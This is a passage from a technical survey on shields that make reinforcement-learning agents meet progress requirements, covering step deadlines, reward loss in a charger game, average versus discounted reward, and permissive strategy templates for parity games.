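The same thing happens with GR(1) requirements, where the agent must make progress only if certain conditions in the environment keep recurring. Suppose a second robot shares the charger, and our robot must charge infinitely often if the charger is free infinitely often. No shield can guarantee that our robot charges within a fixed number of steps, because the second robot may occupy the charger for longer than that. But a shield with finite memory limits how many times the charger can become free before our robot uses it.

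Alur and Henzinger give this result for one promise and one goal. For any such restriction, there is a number k such that play reaches the goal at least once in every stretch where the promise comes true k times.

When the environment has several promises to keep, a round is a stretch of play in which it keeps each promise at least once. Let N be the number of game states multiplied by the number of memory states. If more than N rounds pass without a visit to one of the agent's goals, two of these rounds end with the same game state and the same memory state. The shield would then allow the play between them to repeat forever, with the environment keeping all its promises and the agent never visiting that goal, which would break the requirement. The shield therefore allows at most N rounds without a visit to any given goal, but a round can take any number of steps. A designer who needs a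 limit in steps or hours has to add an assumption about how quickly the environment keeps its promises.

### The price in the charger game

With a cap of m, the robot's longest trip takes m + 2 steps. Suppose m is odd and the robot goes to A first. Its moves between the work sites then earn 3, 1, 3 and so on, ending with a 3. That makes (m + 1)/2 moves worth 3 and (m − 1)/2 moves worth 1, for a total of 2m + 1. The two moves out and back earn nothing, so the best average is

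(2m + 1)/(m + 2) = 2 − 3/(m + 2).

Without the requirement, the robot would average 2 per step, so the loss per step is 3/(m + 2), or 3/d. The two steps spent on charging would otherwise have earned 4 on average, but the robot regains 1 because its work on each trip starts and ends with the better move. Each visit to the charger therefore loses 3, and the deadline determines how many steps this loss is spread over.

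| Cap m | Deadline d | Best average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 11 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 29 | 31 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 101 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

Raising an odd cap by one does not increase the robot's average reward. A cap of 4 makes the shield strictly more permissive than a cap of 3, but a full trip then earns 8 in six steps, or 1.33 per step. The robot does better to make only three moves between the sites and keep its average of 1.40.

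A loss of order 1/d is common, but it requires the agent's best guaranteed average reward, v, to be the same from every state in the winning region. Here v is the best average the agent can guarantee while staying in the region, ignoring the need to make progress. The agent can then follow a policy that earns v until the shield is about to block it, go to the goal, and start again. Each detour and restart together reduce the total reward by at most a fixed amount c, which depends on the game but not on the deadline. The shield starts blocking moves only when at most R steps remain, so at least d − R steps pass between a goal visit and the next forced detour. The average loss is therefore at most c/(d − R).

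If visiting the goal has lasting consequences, a longer deadline may not reduce the loss. Wen and colleagues describe a game with two states, in which every move from the first state earns 10 and every move from the second earns 0. The agent can stay in the first state for any finite number of moves, but then it must go to the second, and it cannot come back. Its long-run average is 0 under every deadline, compared with 10 if it never leaves.

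Discounting makes the same loss look small. If the agent makes k moves from the first state, including the move that leaves it, its discounted return is 10(1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ), which approaches the return from staying forever as k grows. No winning strategy is best, because making one more move before leaving always gives a higher return.

### Learning inside a permissive strategy

Wen and colleagues published the main experiment on the drawbacks of deadlines in 2015. They assume that the designer knows the requirement but not the reward, and they split the problem into two stages. The designer first computes a permissive strategy, which includes every memoryless winning strategy, builds its memory into the game, and deletes the moves it forbids. Every play in the new game then meets the requirement, whatever the learner does.

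The agent then learns inside this game with an algorithm called maximin-Q. The algorithm estimates the discounted return of every move, assuming that the agent will choose its best move and the environment will choose the move that is worst for the agent. Under the usual conditions for convergence, it finds the best strategy in the restricted game. If the permissive strategy includes all winning strategies, this is also the best strategy overall. Otherwise the agent still meets the requirement, but the restriction may exclude better strategies.

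Their test case has two robots taking turns on a square grid. The environment's robot must move to a neighbouring cell on each turn, while the learner's robot may also stay where it is. The learner's robot earns a reward of 1 whenever its move puts the two robots diagonally next to each other. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return cannot exceed 10.

When the only rule was to avoid collisions, the method worked exactly as the theory predicts. On a 4-by-4 grid, the robot learned returns of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 from starting positions where it needed zero, one, two and three steps before it could start earning. These are the highest possible returns from those positions. The largest grid, 10 by 10, had 19,440 game states and took about 15.6 million learning iterations.

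Wen and colleagues also added a GR(1) requirement to the 4-by-4 game. The learner's robot had to visit two opposite corners infinitely often, provided that the other robot visited the remaining two infinitely often. The learned returns fell to between roughly 1.5 and 5.5. Wen and colleagues point out that the requirement itself explains almost none of this drop, because the robot could follow the best collision-avoiding strategy for as many moves as it liked before turning to the corners. The returns fell because the permissive strategy left out the strategies that do this. Since the requirement depends on the other robot's visits to its own corners, counting rounds would fit it better than a longer step deadline.

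In the deadline experiment, a robot on a 3-by-3 grid had to visit one of two given cells infinitely often, whatever a second robot did. The experiment compared a memoryless permissive strategy with six counters, which limit how many moves the robot can make between visits.

| Restriction | Highest learned return | Shortfall from 10 | Learning iterations | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 5.74 | 4.26 | 200,000 | 10 s |
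| Counter up to 4 | 8.09 | 1.91 | 190,000 | 10 s |
| Counter up to 6 | 8.87 | 1.13 | 330,000 | 16 s |
| Counter up to 8 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 550,000 | 27 s |
| Counter up to 10 | 9.46 | 0.54 | 830,000 | 42 s |
| Counter up to 14 | 9.70 | 0.30 | 1,720,000 | 84 s |
| Counter up to 20 | 9.86 | 0.14 | 5,340,000 | 276 s |

The returns follow a simple pattern. With k as the counter's maximum, or 2 for the memoryless strategy, all seven are equal to

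10 − 0.9ᵏ/(1 − 0.9ᵏ)

to four decimal places. This is the return of a robot that earns 1 on every move except one in every k. As in the charger game, each goal visit has a fixed price, in this case a single missed reward, and a longer deadline makes the robot pay it less often. The average loss per move would be 1/k. The discounted shortfall falls faster, because a longer deadline also pushes the first missed reward further into the future.

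These figures are the highest returns over all starting states, so they understate the shortfall from every restriction. If the same pattern holds for a robot that is just about to miss a reward, its shortfall with a counter of 20 is about 1.14 instead of 0.14.

As the counter increases, the number of learning iterations grows faster than the return. Raising the counter from 4 to 20 makes the deadline five times as long but requires 28 times as many iterations. The last increase, from 14 to 20, triples the iterations and raises the return by 0.16. The experiment uses a tiny grid and a learning method that keeps a separate estimate for every move in every state, so the exact ratios don't carry over to neural networks. It also includes the counter in the game state, where the learner can observe it.

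At the short end of the series, a counter of 4 took no more learning than the memoryless strategy and earned much more. For a designer, a short deadline with a little memory can therefore be a much better default than the simplest winning strategy.

### Counting departures instead of steps

A step counter also counts the steps that the agent takes toward the goal. *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems* (Ehlers, 2019), a set of summer-school lecture slides, describes a shield that instead counts the agent's departures from a winning strategy. The counter starts at n and drops by one whenever the agent's action differs from the strategy's. The shield still replaces any action that could lead out of the winning region. When the counter reaches zero, the shield enforces the strategy's choices. It resets the counter to n whenever the agent reaches the goal.

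This shield necessarily has a deadline too. If the winning strategy alone reaches the goal within T steps from any state, then the agent reaches it within (n + 1)T steps even if it departs from the strategy n times. Only departures use up the agent's budget, so an obstacle that delays the agent doesn't leave it with less freedom later.

The drawback is that the budget depends on which winning strategy the designer starts with. In the charger game, if that strategy goes from C to A and from either work site to C, a robot uses one unit of its budget when it chooses to go to B first, even though this choice is harmless. If the strategy allows both moves from C, a budget of n is the same as a cap of n. Ehlers therefore recommends starting from a strategy that leaves several moves open. The method extends to parity objectives, with a list of counters instead of one.

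### Deadlines measured in time

In many applications the deadline is measured in seconds, and the agent chooses when to act as well as what to do. *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) studies such timed games. Here too, a deadline turns reaching a goal into a safety requirement, with a unique most permissive strategy. The method computes this strategy with the tool Uppaal-Tiga, then searches among the strategies it allows for the one with the lowest expected cost. The learner starts by choosing at random among the allowed moves, simulates many runs, keeps those with the lowest cost and adjusts its choices to resemble them.

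In their introductory example, a choice comes up at a random moment between 0 and 100, and the process must end by time 210. The agent has three main options:

| Option | Longest time to the end | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take action b at once | 140 | 160 |
| Take action a at once | 120 | 270 |
| Wait | 100 | 380 |

Without a deadline, the agent would always take b, at a cost of 160. With the deadline, b is safe only if the choice comes up by time 70, and a only if it comes up by time 90. After time 90, the agent has to wait. If the agent always takes the cheapest safe option, its average cost is 0.7 × 160 + 0.2 × 270 + 0.1 × 380 = 204.

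Always waiting also meets the deadline, at a cost of 380, and Uppaal-Tiga returns this strategy if it stops at the first one that works. The deadline itself therefore accounts for 44 of the extra cost, and a poor choice among the strategies that meet it accounts for another 176. Picking at random among the moves that a permissive strategy allows costs about 404, more than always waiting, so the agent benefits from a permissive strategy only after learning which moves to pick. After learning, the estimated cost was between 203.7 and 206.3, depending on how the program represented the strategy.

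Learning reduces cost less when the deadline is tight. David and colleagues also generated larger scheduling problems at random. In two problems without a deadline, the best learned strategies reduced cost by 44% and 55% compared with choosing at random. In two problems with the tightest deadline Uppaal-Tiga could guarantee, the reductions were 30% and 22%. All these processes end once they reach the goal, so the experiments do not test a deadline that restarts after each visit to the goal.

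*Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) handles recurring deadlines for physical systems with continuous motion. A Simplex architecture combines a fast, unverified controller with a slower baseline controller that is proven correct. It switches to the baseline whenever the fast controller would otherwise take the system out of the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline is guaranteed to meet the requirement.

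The requirements have the form "whenever one thing happens, another must follow within t time units". For example, whenever the water level in a tank falls below 0.12 metres, it must be back up to 0.3 metres within 30 time units. A monitor starts a clock when the level drops and enters a bad state if the clock passes 30. The clock works like the counter in a deadline shield.

The recoverable region depends on one particular baseline controller. A deadline shield allows a move if any strategy could still meet the deadline afterwards, but the switch allows it only if the baseline could, so the switch can intervene unnecessarily. Calculations for continuous systems also have to overestimate where the system might go, which shrinks the proven region further. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this second problem by extending the proof while the system runs. If the fast controller is about to leave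 the proven region, the program checks whether the baseline could also recover from the new states and, if so, adds them to the region.

Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car that had to leave the curb within 2 time units of touching it. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, while each extension took less than a second. The first lap needed many extensions, but later laps settled at about 40 each. Trying to add a larger area each time reduced the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803, but more attempts failed, and the baseline had to take over 268 times instead of 123. They left the combination with reinforcement learning for future work, so these results measure how often the shield interferes, not what an agent learns under it.

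*Back on Track* (2026) replaces the clock with a learned estimate of progress. A program learns the estimate from recordings of a policy at work. Its value falls towards −1 as the policy approaches the end of its task and rises towards +1 otherwise. A monitor averages the latest few values. When the average exceeds a threshold that varies over time, a planner searches a learned model of the world for a short correction, carries it out and hands control back to the policy. This method needs no game graph or fixed number of steps, and it can leave alone a slow policy that is still making progress. But it can't guarantee a deadline, because the estimate and the world model are both learned from data, and an error in either can leave the policy stuck for any length of time.

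## Can the reward select the strategy?

A designer who knows the rewards can compare winning restrictions by how much the agent could earn under each. This settles the choice between the two one-way rules, which comparing their permissiveness did not. If the move from B to A is forbidden, the robot can earn an average of 1 per step, three times as much as it can if the move from A to B is forbidden.

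The comparison works for any finite list of restrictions with finite memory. For each restriction, the designer adds its memory to the game graph, deletes the moves it forbids and computes the best average reward in the remaining graph.

Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) propose using rewards in this way in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*. Their main example is an arbiter, a program that decides when a client may use a shared resource. A designer could add rules to exclude clumsy arbiters, but these are easy to forget and hard to get right, and they may exclude good arbiters too. Bloem and colleagues especially dislike fixed deadlines, because the right number of steps depends on the length of a step and the number of clients. They prefer to require a response "eventually" and give later responses a lower reward.

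The designer must then choose the right reward. Suppose an arbiter must grant each request either at once or one step later. One arbiter grants access at every step, another grants each request at once, and a third waits a step whenever it can. If every step without a grant earns 1, their worst-case averages are 0, 0 and ½, so the third scores highest. If every step earns 1 except those with an unnecessary grant, the averages are 0, 1 and 1, so the last two tie.

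Ties are common when the designer looks only at the worst case. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two arbiters for two clients. One alternates between the clients, while the other follows the requests and alternates only when both clients ask at once. They do equally well if both clients ask all the time. If each client asks with probability one half at every step, the first averages 1.5 and the second 1.67. The designer needs to know the probabilities as well as the rewards to see this difference, but a game graph records only which outcomes are possible.

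Reward is less helpful for choosing a cap in the charger game. The highest cap on any list of odd caps earns the most, so the choice of list already determines the deadline.

### Average reward: the best strategy needs unlimited memory

Without a list, the designer can ask for the best average reward of any winning strategy. In the charger game this is 2, the same as for the endless shuttle, and the robot can reach it exactly. It goes to A first in every absence and makes one move between the work sites in the first absence, two in the second, and j in the jth. An absence with j such moves takes j + 2 steps. Compared with 2 per step, it loses 3 if j is odd and 4 if j is even. After n absences the robot has taken n(n + 5)/2 steps and its average is about

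2 − 7/(n + 5),

which tends to 2. Bouyer and colleagues prove that a strategy of this kind is optimal whenever the agent makes all the moves. In round i, the agent visits the goal and then follows the best cycle from which it can return to the goal for i steps.

No strategy with finite memory reaches the optimal average of 2, because finite memory limits the length of an absence and each visit to the charger reduces the total reward by at least 3. But finite-memory strategies can come as close as the designer likes. For example, capping absences at 299 gives an average within 0.01 of the optimum.

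A strategy with the best long-run average can still do worse for a long time. A robot with a fixed cap of 99 averages 1.97 over each full trip. The robot with growing absences averages less than that for roughly its first 27,000 steps. By the time it catches up, it stays away from the charger for more than 230 steps at a time.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005) solve the general problem, with an opponent, in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games*. Bouyer and colleagues translate penalties for blocked moves into the same kind of game, but here the numbers are the agent's actual rewards. The value of a play is its long-run average reward if it meets the parity objective and minus infinity otherwise, so no amount of reward can make up for missing the objective. In their example, two states give a reward of 10 each and the goal state gives 2. A memoryless agent that meets the objective has to alternate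 between the goal and a state with reward 10, for an average of 6. An agent with k memory states can average at most 10 − 8/(3k), while one that visits the goal less and less often averages 10.

An opponent complicates this because it may keep the agent away from the goal. Suppose the highest number in the game is even. The optimal strategy again works in rounds:

1. The agent plays for reward, for long enough to outweigh any losses from the previous round.
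2. While the opponent keeps the play in the part of the graph where the agent can't force a visit to a highest-numbered state, the agent follows a good strategy for that smaller part.
3. Once the play leaves that part, the agent forces the visit and starts the next round.

If the opponent keeps the play in the smaller part forever, the strategy for that part meets the objective by itself. Otherwise the highest number, which is even, keeps coming up. The algorithm can therefore solve a game by solving smaller ones, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of different parity numbers. This hardly matters for a Büchi objective, which has only two. For that case, the algorithms in *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Svozil, 2017) match the best known time bounds for maximising the average reward without a progress requirement.

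### Building the optimum from end components

When chance takes the opponent's place, the calculation becomes easier to follow. The basic unit is the end component, a set of states in which the agent can stay forever, whatever chance does, and in which it can get from any state to any other with probability one. However the agent plays, the states it visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. The 2010 method of Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues uses this fact to find the optimum in three steps:

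1. Find the largest end components in which the highest parity number is even. An agent that keeps visiting every state of such a component meets the objective.
2. Compute the best average reward within each of these components, ignoring the need to make progress.
3. Treat each average as a prize for entering the component, and find the strategy with the highest expected prize.

The agent can safely ignore progress in step 2 because the average reward it loses by visiting the highest-numbered state shrinks toward zero over the rounds. Suppose it takes kᵢ steps to reach that state in round i. It then plays purely for reward for at least i × kᵢ × β steps, where β is the largest reward, and for longer if the average needs more time to settle. The average reward in round i is then at least v − 2/i, where v is the component's best average.

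In the charger game, A and B form an end component whose highest number is 1, so the robot is not allowed to stay there forever. All three states together form another, whose highest number is 2. The best average reward within it is 2, which the robot gets by shuttling between A and B, and this average is the value of the whole game.

The calculation takes polynomial time, as does checking whether the optimum needs memory. Either a memoryless strategy is optimal or every optimal strategy needs infinite memory, so adding finite memory never helps to reach the optimum exactly. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) also uses end components and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

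These strategies meet the requirement with probability one. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that requiring certainty instead would make the problem at least as hard as solving parity games, for which they knew no polynomial-time algorithm. This obstacle does not apply to Büchi objectives, because the attractor construction solves those games in polynomial time.

Their experiments also show how much deadlines reduce the reward when the designer knows the rewards. With four clients and no limit on waiting, the best arbiter earned 2.520 per step. The best arbiter that granted every request within four steps earned 2.366 and needed 125 states instead of 8. With two clients and a limit of two steps, the loss was only 0.004.

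### Discounted reward: no best strategy exists

Discounting changes the answer. Let λ be 0.9 and let the robot start at A. If it shuttles forever, its return is

3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3.9/0.19 ≈ 20.53.

No winning strategy earns this much. Any winning strategy eventually goes to the charger, say from A, and from that moment it earns some return W below 20.53. If the robot first makes one more round trip from A to B and back, its return from the same moment becomes 3.9 + 0.81W, which is greater than W whenever W is below 3.9/0.19 ≈ 20.53. The same argument works at B, so another delay always increases the return. With caps of 1, 9 and 29, the best returns are 11.07, 18.92 and 20.39, and a cap of 99 gives a return within 0.0001 of the ceiling.

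Delay can be a problem even when nothing rewards it. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a system with two states in which the agent only has to reach the second state eventually. Both states have the highest possible value, because the agent can still succeed from either. A policy that always picks a move with the highest value may therefore stay in the first state forever. The suggested remedy is to reach the best score in the shortest time. In the charger game, the robot would then go out and straight back, for an average reward of 0.

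*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, by Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), is about maximising discounted reward while meeting an omega-regular requirement. They say in the abstract that the policy meets the requirement "with certainty", meaning with probability one. They prove that an optimal policy may not exist, using an example much like the two-state game of Wen and colleagues.

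They also prove that a simple policy can come within any ε of the ceiling. For k steps it stays in the winning region but otherwise ignores progress, and then it switches permanently to a policy that visits the goal infinitely often. Steps after the switch contribute at most rλᵏ/(1 − λ) to the return, where r is the largest reward, so a large enough k makes their contribution negligible. The policy needs only a counter up to k. A memoryless policy that picks its moves at random can do equally well, and the calculation takes polynomial time in both cases.

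A strategy that is near-optimal in this sense can still be useless in practice. In the charger game, the robot could shuttle for 73 moves, then move between the charger and A forever without earning anything. Its discounted return would be within 0.01 of the ceiling, but its long-run average would be 0. A discount factor of 0.9 is therefore unsuitable for choosing the shield if the designer cares about the robot's long-term performance.

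### What "optimal shield" can mean

For safety, "optimal shield" has a clear meaning because the most permissive shield allows the best safe policy. For progress in the charger game, the term has no meaning under discounted reward, because for every shield there is another that lets the agent earn more. Under average reward, some shields allow the optimum, but only those with no fixed limit on absences, and infinitely many of them tie. Anyone who calls a progress shield optimal therefore needs to add that it is optimal among a certain list of shields, within a certain memory limit, or to within some ε.

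The reward favours ever-longer absences in this game because staying away costs nothing. If delay has a price, as Bloem and colleagues recommend, the reward can select a deadline. Suppose an absence of d steps causes battery wear worth d²/40. For odd d, the average becomes

2 − 3/d − d/40,

which is highest at d = 11, a cap of 9. The optimum now exists and needs only a small counter. A fixed charge for each step away from C would not have this effect, because very long absences would all cost about the same per step. The designer needs a cost that grows faster than the length of the absence, and has to know roughly how fast. When such a cost is real and measurable, this seems a better basis for a deadline than a round number.

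### Letting the agent learn the trade-off

The methods so far need a full model, but a learning agent can search for a policy that balances reward and progress without one. Zeitler and colleagues do this by adding a step counter to the environment and changing the reward. After a certain step, each visit to the goal gives the agent a small chance of passing a test, and if it hasn't passed by a later step, it receives a large penalty. An agent that keeps visiting the goal will almost certainly pass in time. An agent whose policy might stop visiting it has a fixed chance of failing, so a large enough penalty makes that policy worse than one that keeps visiting. In theory, suitable settings always exist, but they depend on the smallest probabilities in the environment, which a learner usually doesn't know.

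The main experiments used simulated aircraft that follow a leader. At each step the agent chose between a cautious controller and an experimental one, and received a reward of 1 whenever it chose the experimental one. In two tasks, a single aircraft had to reach a target region once. In a third task, two aircraft had to visit the region infinitely often without coming too close to each other. The table shows results for proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm, trained with and without the progress requirement. Rewards are percentages of the maximum, and success means an episode met all the requirements.

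| Task | Reward without | Success without | Reward with | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft | 78.4% | 2% | 53.1% | 100% |
| One aircraft, obstacles | 94.3% | 20% | 89.2% | 100% |
| Two aircraft | 99.2% | 0% | 59.4% | 100% |

Of the algorithms tested, only this one met the requirements in all three tasks. Success with two aircraft is evidence for repeated visits only within a limited episode, since no experiment can test "infinitely often". The experiment also can't show how much reward was lost to the requirement and how much to imperfect learning, because nobody knows the best possible reward.

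In one task, a satellite had to move to another orbit with as little thrust as possible, and the learned policies can be compared with a known theoretical minimum. The best policy used 57% more energy than the minimum. With an obstacle in the way, the best policy used only 37% more, even though the task was harder, so noisy training probably caused much of the excess. None of these agents had a shield or any other restriction on their behaviour during training.

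In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) argue that average reward suits never-ending tasks better than discounting does. In their example, an agent earns 1 each time it stays in one state and nothing in a goal state. If the agent stays k times before each visit to the goal, two of every k + 2 steps earn nothing, so its average is k/(k + 2). This is within ε of the maximum of 1 if k is at least 2/ε − 2, but the agent reaches 1 only if it keeps increasing k.

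Kazemi and colleagues give the agent a random alarm. While the alarm is off, the agent collects its normal reward. At each step the alarm goes on with probability β, and from then on every step earns less than the worst normal step until the agent makes progress. The agent therefore learns to earn as much as possible between alarms and to head for the goal as soon as one starts. Kazemi and colleagues prove that for a small enough β, and a large enough penalty for switching the alarm off without making progress, the best policy in this modified problem meets the requirement with probability one, comes within ε of the optimum and needs only finite memory. Lowering β towards zero over time gives an exactly optimal policy, but that policy needs infinite memory. In the charger game with β = 0.05, the robot would have no fixed deadline because the alarm is random, but it would work for about 20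 steps between alarms and earn an average of about 1.8 per step.

The agent learns with differential Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q for every move in every state and a running estimate r̄ of the average reward. After a move with reward r, it computes the error

δ = r − r̄ + (highest Q in the next state) − (Q of the move it made),

and then shifts both estimates a little in the direction of δ. A move thus counts as good if it does better than the average, taking into account where it leads. The algorithm needs neither a discount factor nor a model of the environment, and the agent never has to restart from an initial state.

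In seven small test problems with 2 to 28 states, every learned policy met its requirement with probability one. The average reward was 0.999 in the two-state example, where the maximum is 1. In the other six, the optimum was 0 and the results were between −0.1 and 0.004. Training took at most two seconds, but Kazemi and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for each problem.

The method has limits that matter for shielding. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, at least within the part of the environment where it ends up, so the guarantee does not cover environments where a mistake is permanent. The requirement must also be one that no finite opening of a play can violate, which excludes safety rules. The proofs describe only the policy that the agent eventually learns. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves a similar result for omega-regular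 requirements without a separate reward. With probability one, all the learner's policies are optimal from some point on, but the theorem does not limit how long this takes, so an agent that must also make progress while it is still learning needs a shield.

### When the reward is unknown or changes

To select a shield by reward, the designer must first know the reward. Usually the designer builds the shield from the requirement and a model of the environment, before anyone has settled the reward. As Zeitler and colleagues point out, developers often combine several aims into one reward and tune the coefficients by trial and error, so the reward may change many times. A designer who knows the rewards and all the probabilities could compute a good policy directly, leaving the agent little to learn.

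Suppose the designer of the charger robot forbids the move from B to A, and the reward for that move then rises from 1 to 5. The other one-way rule would now let the robot earn 5/3 per step, but however much the robot learns, it can't earn more than 1 per step until the designer rebuilds the shield. It still charges infinitely often, since that guarantee doesn't depend on the reward.

One reply is to leave the reward out of the shield and let the agent learn the reward within a loose restriction, as in Wen and colleagues' two-stage method. With a cap of 1, the shield allows one move between the work sites, in either direction. The robot then learns to go to A first under the old rewards and to B first under the new ones, with the same shield.

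The designer still has to decide how loose the restriction should be, and the right choice depends on the reward. Under the old rewards, each visit to the charger forgoes 3 units of reward, so a cap of 29 lowers the average reward by 0.10 per step. Under the new ones, shuttling earns 4 per step and each visit forgoes 7, so the same cap lowers the average by 0.23. To limit the loss to 0.10, the designer would have to raise the cap to 69. A very high cap chosen in advance would cover both cases, but it lets the agent stay away from the charger much longer, and the agent can take far longer to learn, as Wen and colleagues found in their grid experiments.

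## What do strategy templates fix, and what do they leave open?

A cap makes the designer choose a number before the agent has learned anything. A strategy template postpones that choice by using local rules on moves. In the charger game, a single rule covers every cap. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck developed templates for parity games in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, with engineers rather than learning agents in mind. If an engineer adds a requirement late in a project, or a machine loses an actuator, a controller with only one strategy may need recomputing from scratch, but a template may already contain another strategy that works.

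### Three kinds of rule

Each rule is a formula of linear temporal logic, in which □ means "at every step from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later step". The combination □◇ means "infinitely often", and ◇□ means "at every step from some point on".

| Rule | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe moves S | □¬e for every move e in S | The agent never makes these moves |
| Co-live moves D | ◇□¬e for every move e in D | The agent makes each of these moves only finitely often |
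| Live group H | □◇src(H) → □◇H | If the play keeps returning to states where moves in H start, the agent keeps making moves from H |

Here src(H) is the set of states where the moves in H start. A strategy follows a template if, whatever the environment does, every resulting play satisfies all the template's formulas. A template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from every state in the winning region.

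A live group requires at least one of its moves, not all of them. With the group {A→C, B→C}, a robot that keeps visiting both work sites may make every trip to the charger from B. Two groups of one move each would be stricter, because a robot that keeps visiting A would then have to keep making the move A→C and could not repeat C→A→B→C forever.

### Computing a template for the charger game

The algorithm for a Büchi objective builds the template in layers around the goal:

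1. Compute the winning region, mark every agent move that leaves it as unsafe, and discard the losing states.
2. Start with the set of goal states. Add every state whose moves all lead into the set, and repeat until there are no more to add.
3. Find the states outside the set where the agent has a move into it. Those moves form a live group.
4. Add these states to the set and go back to step 2, until the set covers the winning region.

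In the charger game, every state is winning, so there are no unsafe moves. The set starts as {C}. Step 2 adds nothing, because the robot can avoid C from either work site. Step 3 adds A and B and produces the live group {A→C, B→C}. The set now covers the whole game, so the algorithm stops, and the template consists of this one group.

On a larger map, each round adds another group farther out. Any play that follows the resulting rules wins because it visits the goal infinitely often. If it visited the goal only finitely often, there would be an innermost layer that it visits infinitely often. From that layer, either every move leads inwards or a live group makes the agent move inwards infinitely often. In both cases the play would also visit a layer farther in infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of layer.

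Co-live moves come from a different objective, co-Büchi, which requires the play to eventually stay in a given set of states forever. Suppose site B is closing, so the robot may visit it only finitely many more times. The algorithm finds the states from which the robot can avoid B forever, here A and C, and marks the moves that leave them, A→B and C→B, as co-live. It then works outwards from A and C and marks any move that brings the play no closer to them.

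For parity objectives, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck adapt Zielonka's algorithm, a standard recursive method. If the highest number in the game is even, the algorithm finds the states from which the agent can force a visit to that number, adds live groups that lead there, and solves the rest of the game separately. If the highest number is odd, the algorithm sets aside the states from which the environment can force a visit to it and solves what remains. It then identifies the region of that remainder where the agent wins, marks moves that leave this region as co-live, and adds live groups that lead into it from outside.

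The template algorithms for Büchi and co-Büchi games run in O(nm) time, where n is the number of states and m the number of moves. The algorithm for parity games takes n^(d+O(1)) time, where d is the highest priority, which matches Zielonka's algorithm. In the worst case, computing a template therefore takes no longer than computing a single strategy by the standard methods.

### The template leaves out when to charge

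In the charger game, a play satisfies the live group exactly when it visits C infinitely often, which is the requirement itself. This is because the robot cannot stay at C, so every play visits A or B infinitely often, and the only moves into C are the two in the group. The template therefore allows every winning strategy, including all the caps, the ever-longer absences and both one-way rules. The same holds in any Büchi game where the agent makes all the moves, because no play can return to the goal without crossing each layer on the way.

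Bernet and colleagues' proof that a most permissive shield is impossible concerns restrictions, which allow or forbid moves after each history. A template is a condition on whole infinite plays, so the result doesn't rule it out. A shield that blocked only the moves that break the live group would never block anything, because the robot can always charge later.

The template thus requires charging to recur but doesn't specify when. A working shield needs an additional rule for when to force progress, and choosing that rule brings back the whole problem of choosing a strategy, including the deadlines that every sure shield contains. But because the template identifies the moves that make progress separately from their timing, the designer can change the timing rule later without solving the game again.

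When Anand, Nayak and Schmuck need one concrete strategy, they use a simple timing rule. They delete the unsafe and co-live moves, and at each state the agent cycles through the remaining moves. This takes O(m) time. The resulting strategy is correct, but the procedure ignores reward. In the charger game, the robot soon settles into making each of the six moves once every six steps, which earns it 4. That is an average of two thirds per step, less than the 1 per step it can earn under the better one-way rule.

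Deleting the co-live moves is also stricter than the template, which allows each of them finitely often. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024), which extends templates to games with chance, gives a procedure with two parameters, α < 1 and β ≥ 1. Its strategy chooses moves at random, favours those in live groups, and can still make co-live moves finitely often. It is provably at least as permissive as the strategy obtained by deleting the co-live moves. But somebody has to choose α and β, much like a cap. The STARs shield has a similar parameter, which controls how fast it shifts the agent's action probabilities towards progress.

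### Winning strategies that a template excludes

When the environment also makes moves, a template can exclude winning strategies. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck give an example with three states, a, b and d, where d is the goal. From a, the agent can go to d or b. From b, the environment moves either to d or back to a. From d, the agent returns to a. The algorithm produces the live group {a→d}.

An agent might give the environment one chance to help after each goal visit. It first goes from a to b, and goes straight from a to d only if the environment sends it back. This strategy wins because it reaches the goal at least once every four steps. But if the environment always helps, the play repeats a, b, d forever. The agent then keeps returning to a without ever making the move a→d, so the strategy does not follow the template.

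The agent could comply with almost no loss of reward by ignoring the offer of help at longer and longer intervals. Excluding the strategy therefore has little effect on average reward in this example. Exclusions are more harmful when the designer combines several requirements, because the excluded strategies may be the only ones that meet all of them.

An older approach keeps every winning strategy. In *A Compositional Framework for Controller Synthesis*, Baier, Klein and Klüppelholz (2011) treat a strategy as a generator of decision functions, each a complete rule for acting on what the controller has observed. A most general strategy generates every decision function that guarantees the requirement. Like a template, it describes a set of complete strategies rather than a set of moves allowed after each history, so the impossibility result does not apply. They also show that finite-state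 controllers can realise a most general strategy for safety requirements and for co-safety requirements, which are those that a finite stretch of play can fulfil, such as reaching the charger once. Klein's 2013 thesis, *Compositional Synthesis and Most General Controllers*, extends the existence result to every omega-regular requirement that a controller can enforce, even if the controller observes only part of the system.

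The aim was to handle requirements one at a time. The designer builds a controller for the first requirement, then a second controller for the system that the first one controls, and so on. If a controller removes more behaviour than it must to meet its own requirement, it may remove behaviour needed to meet a later one.

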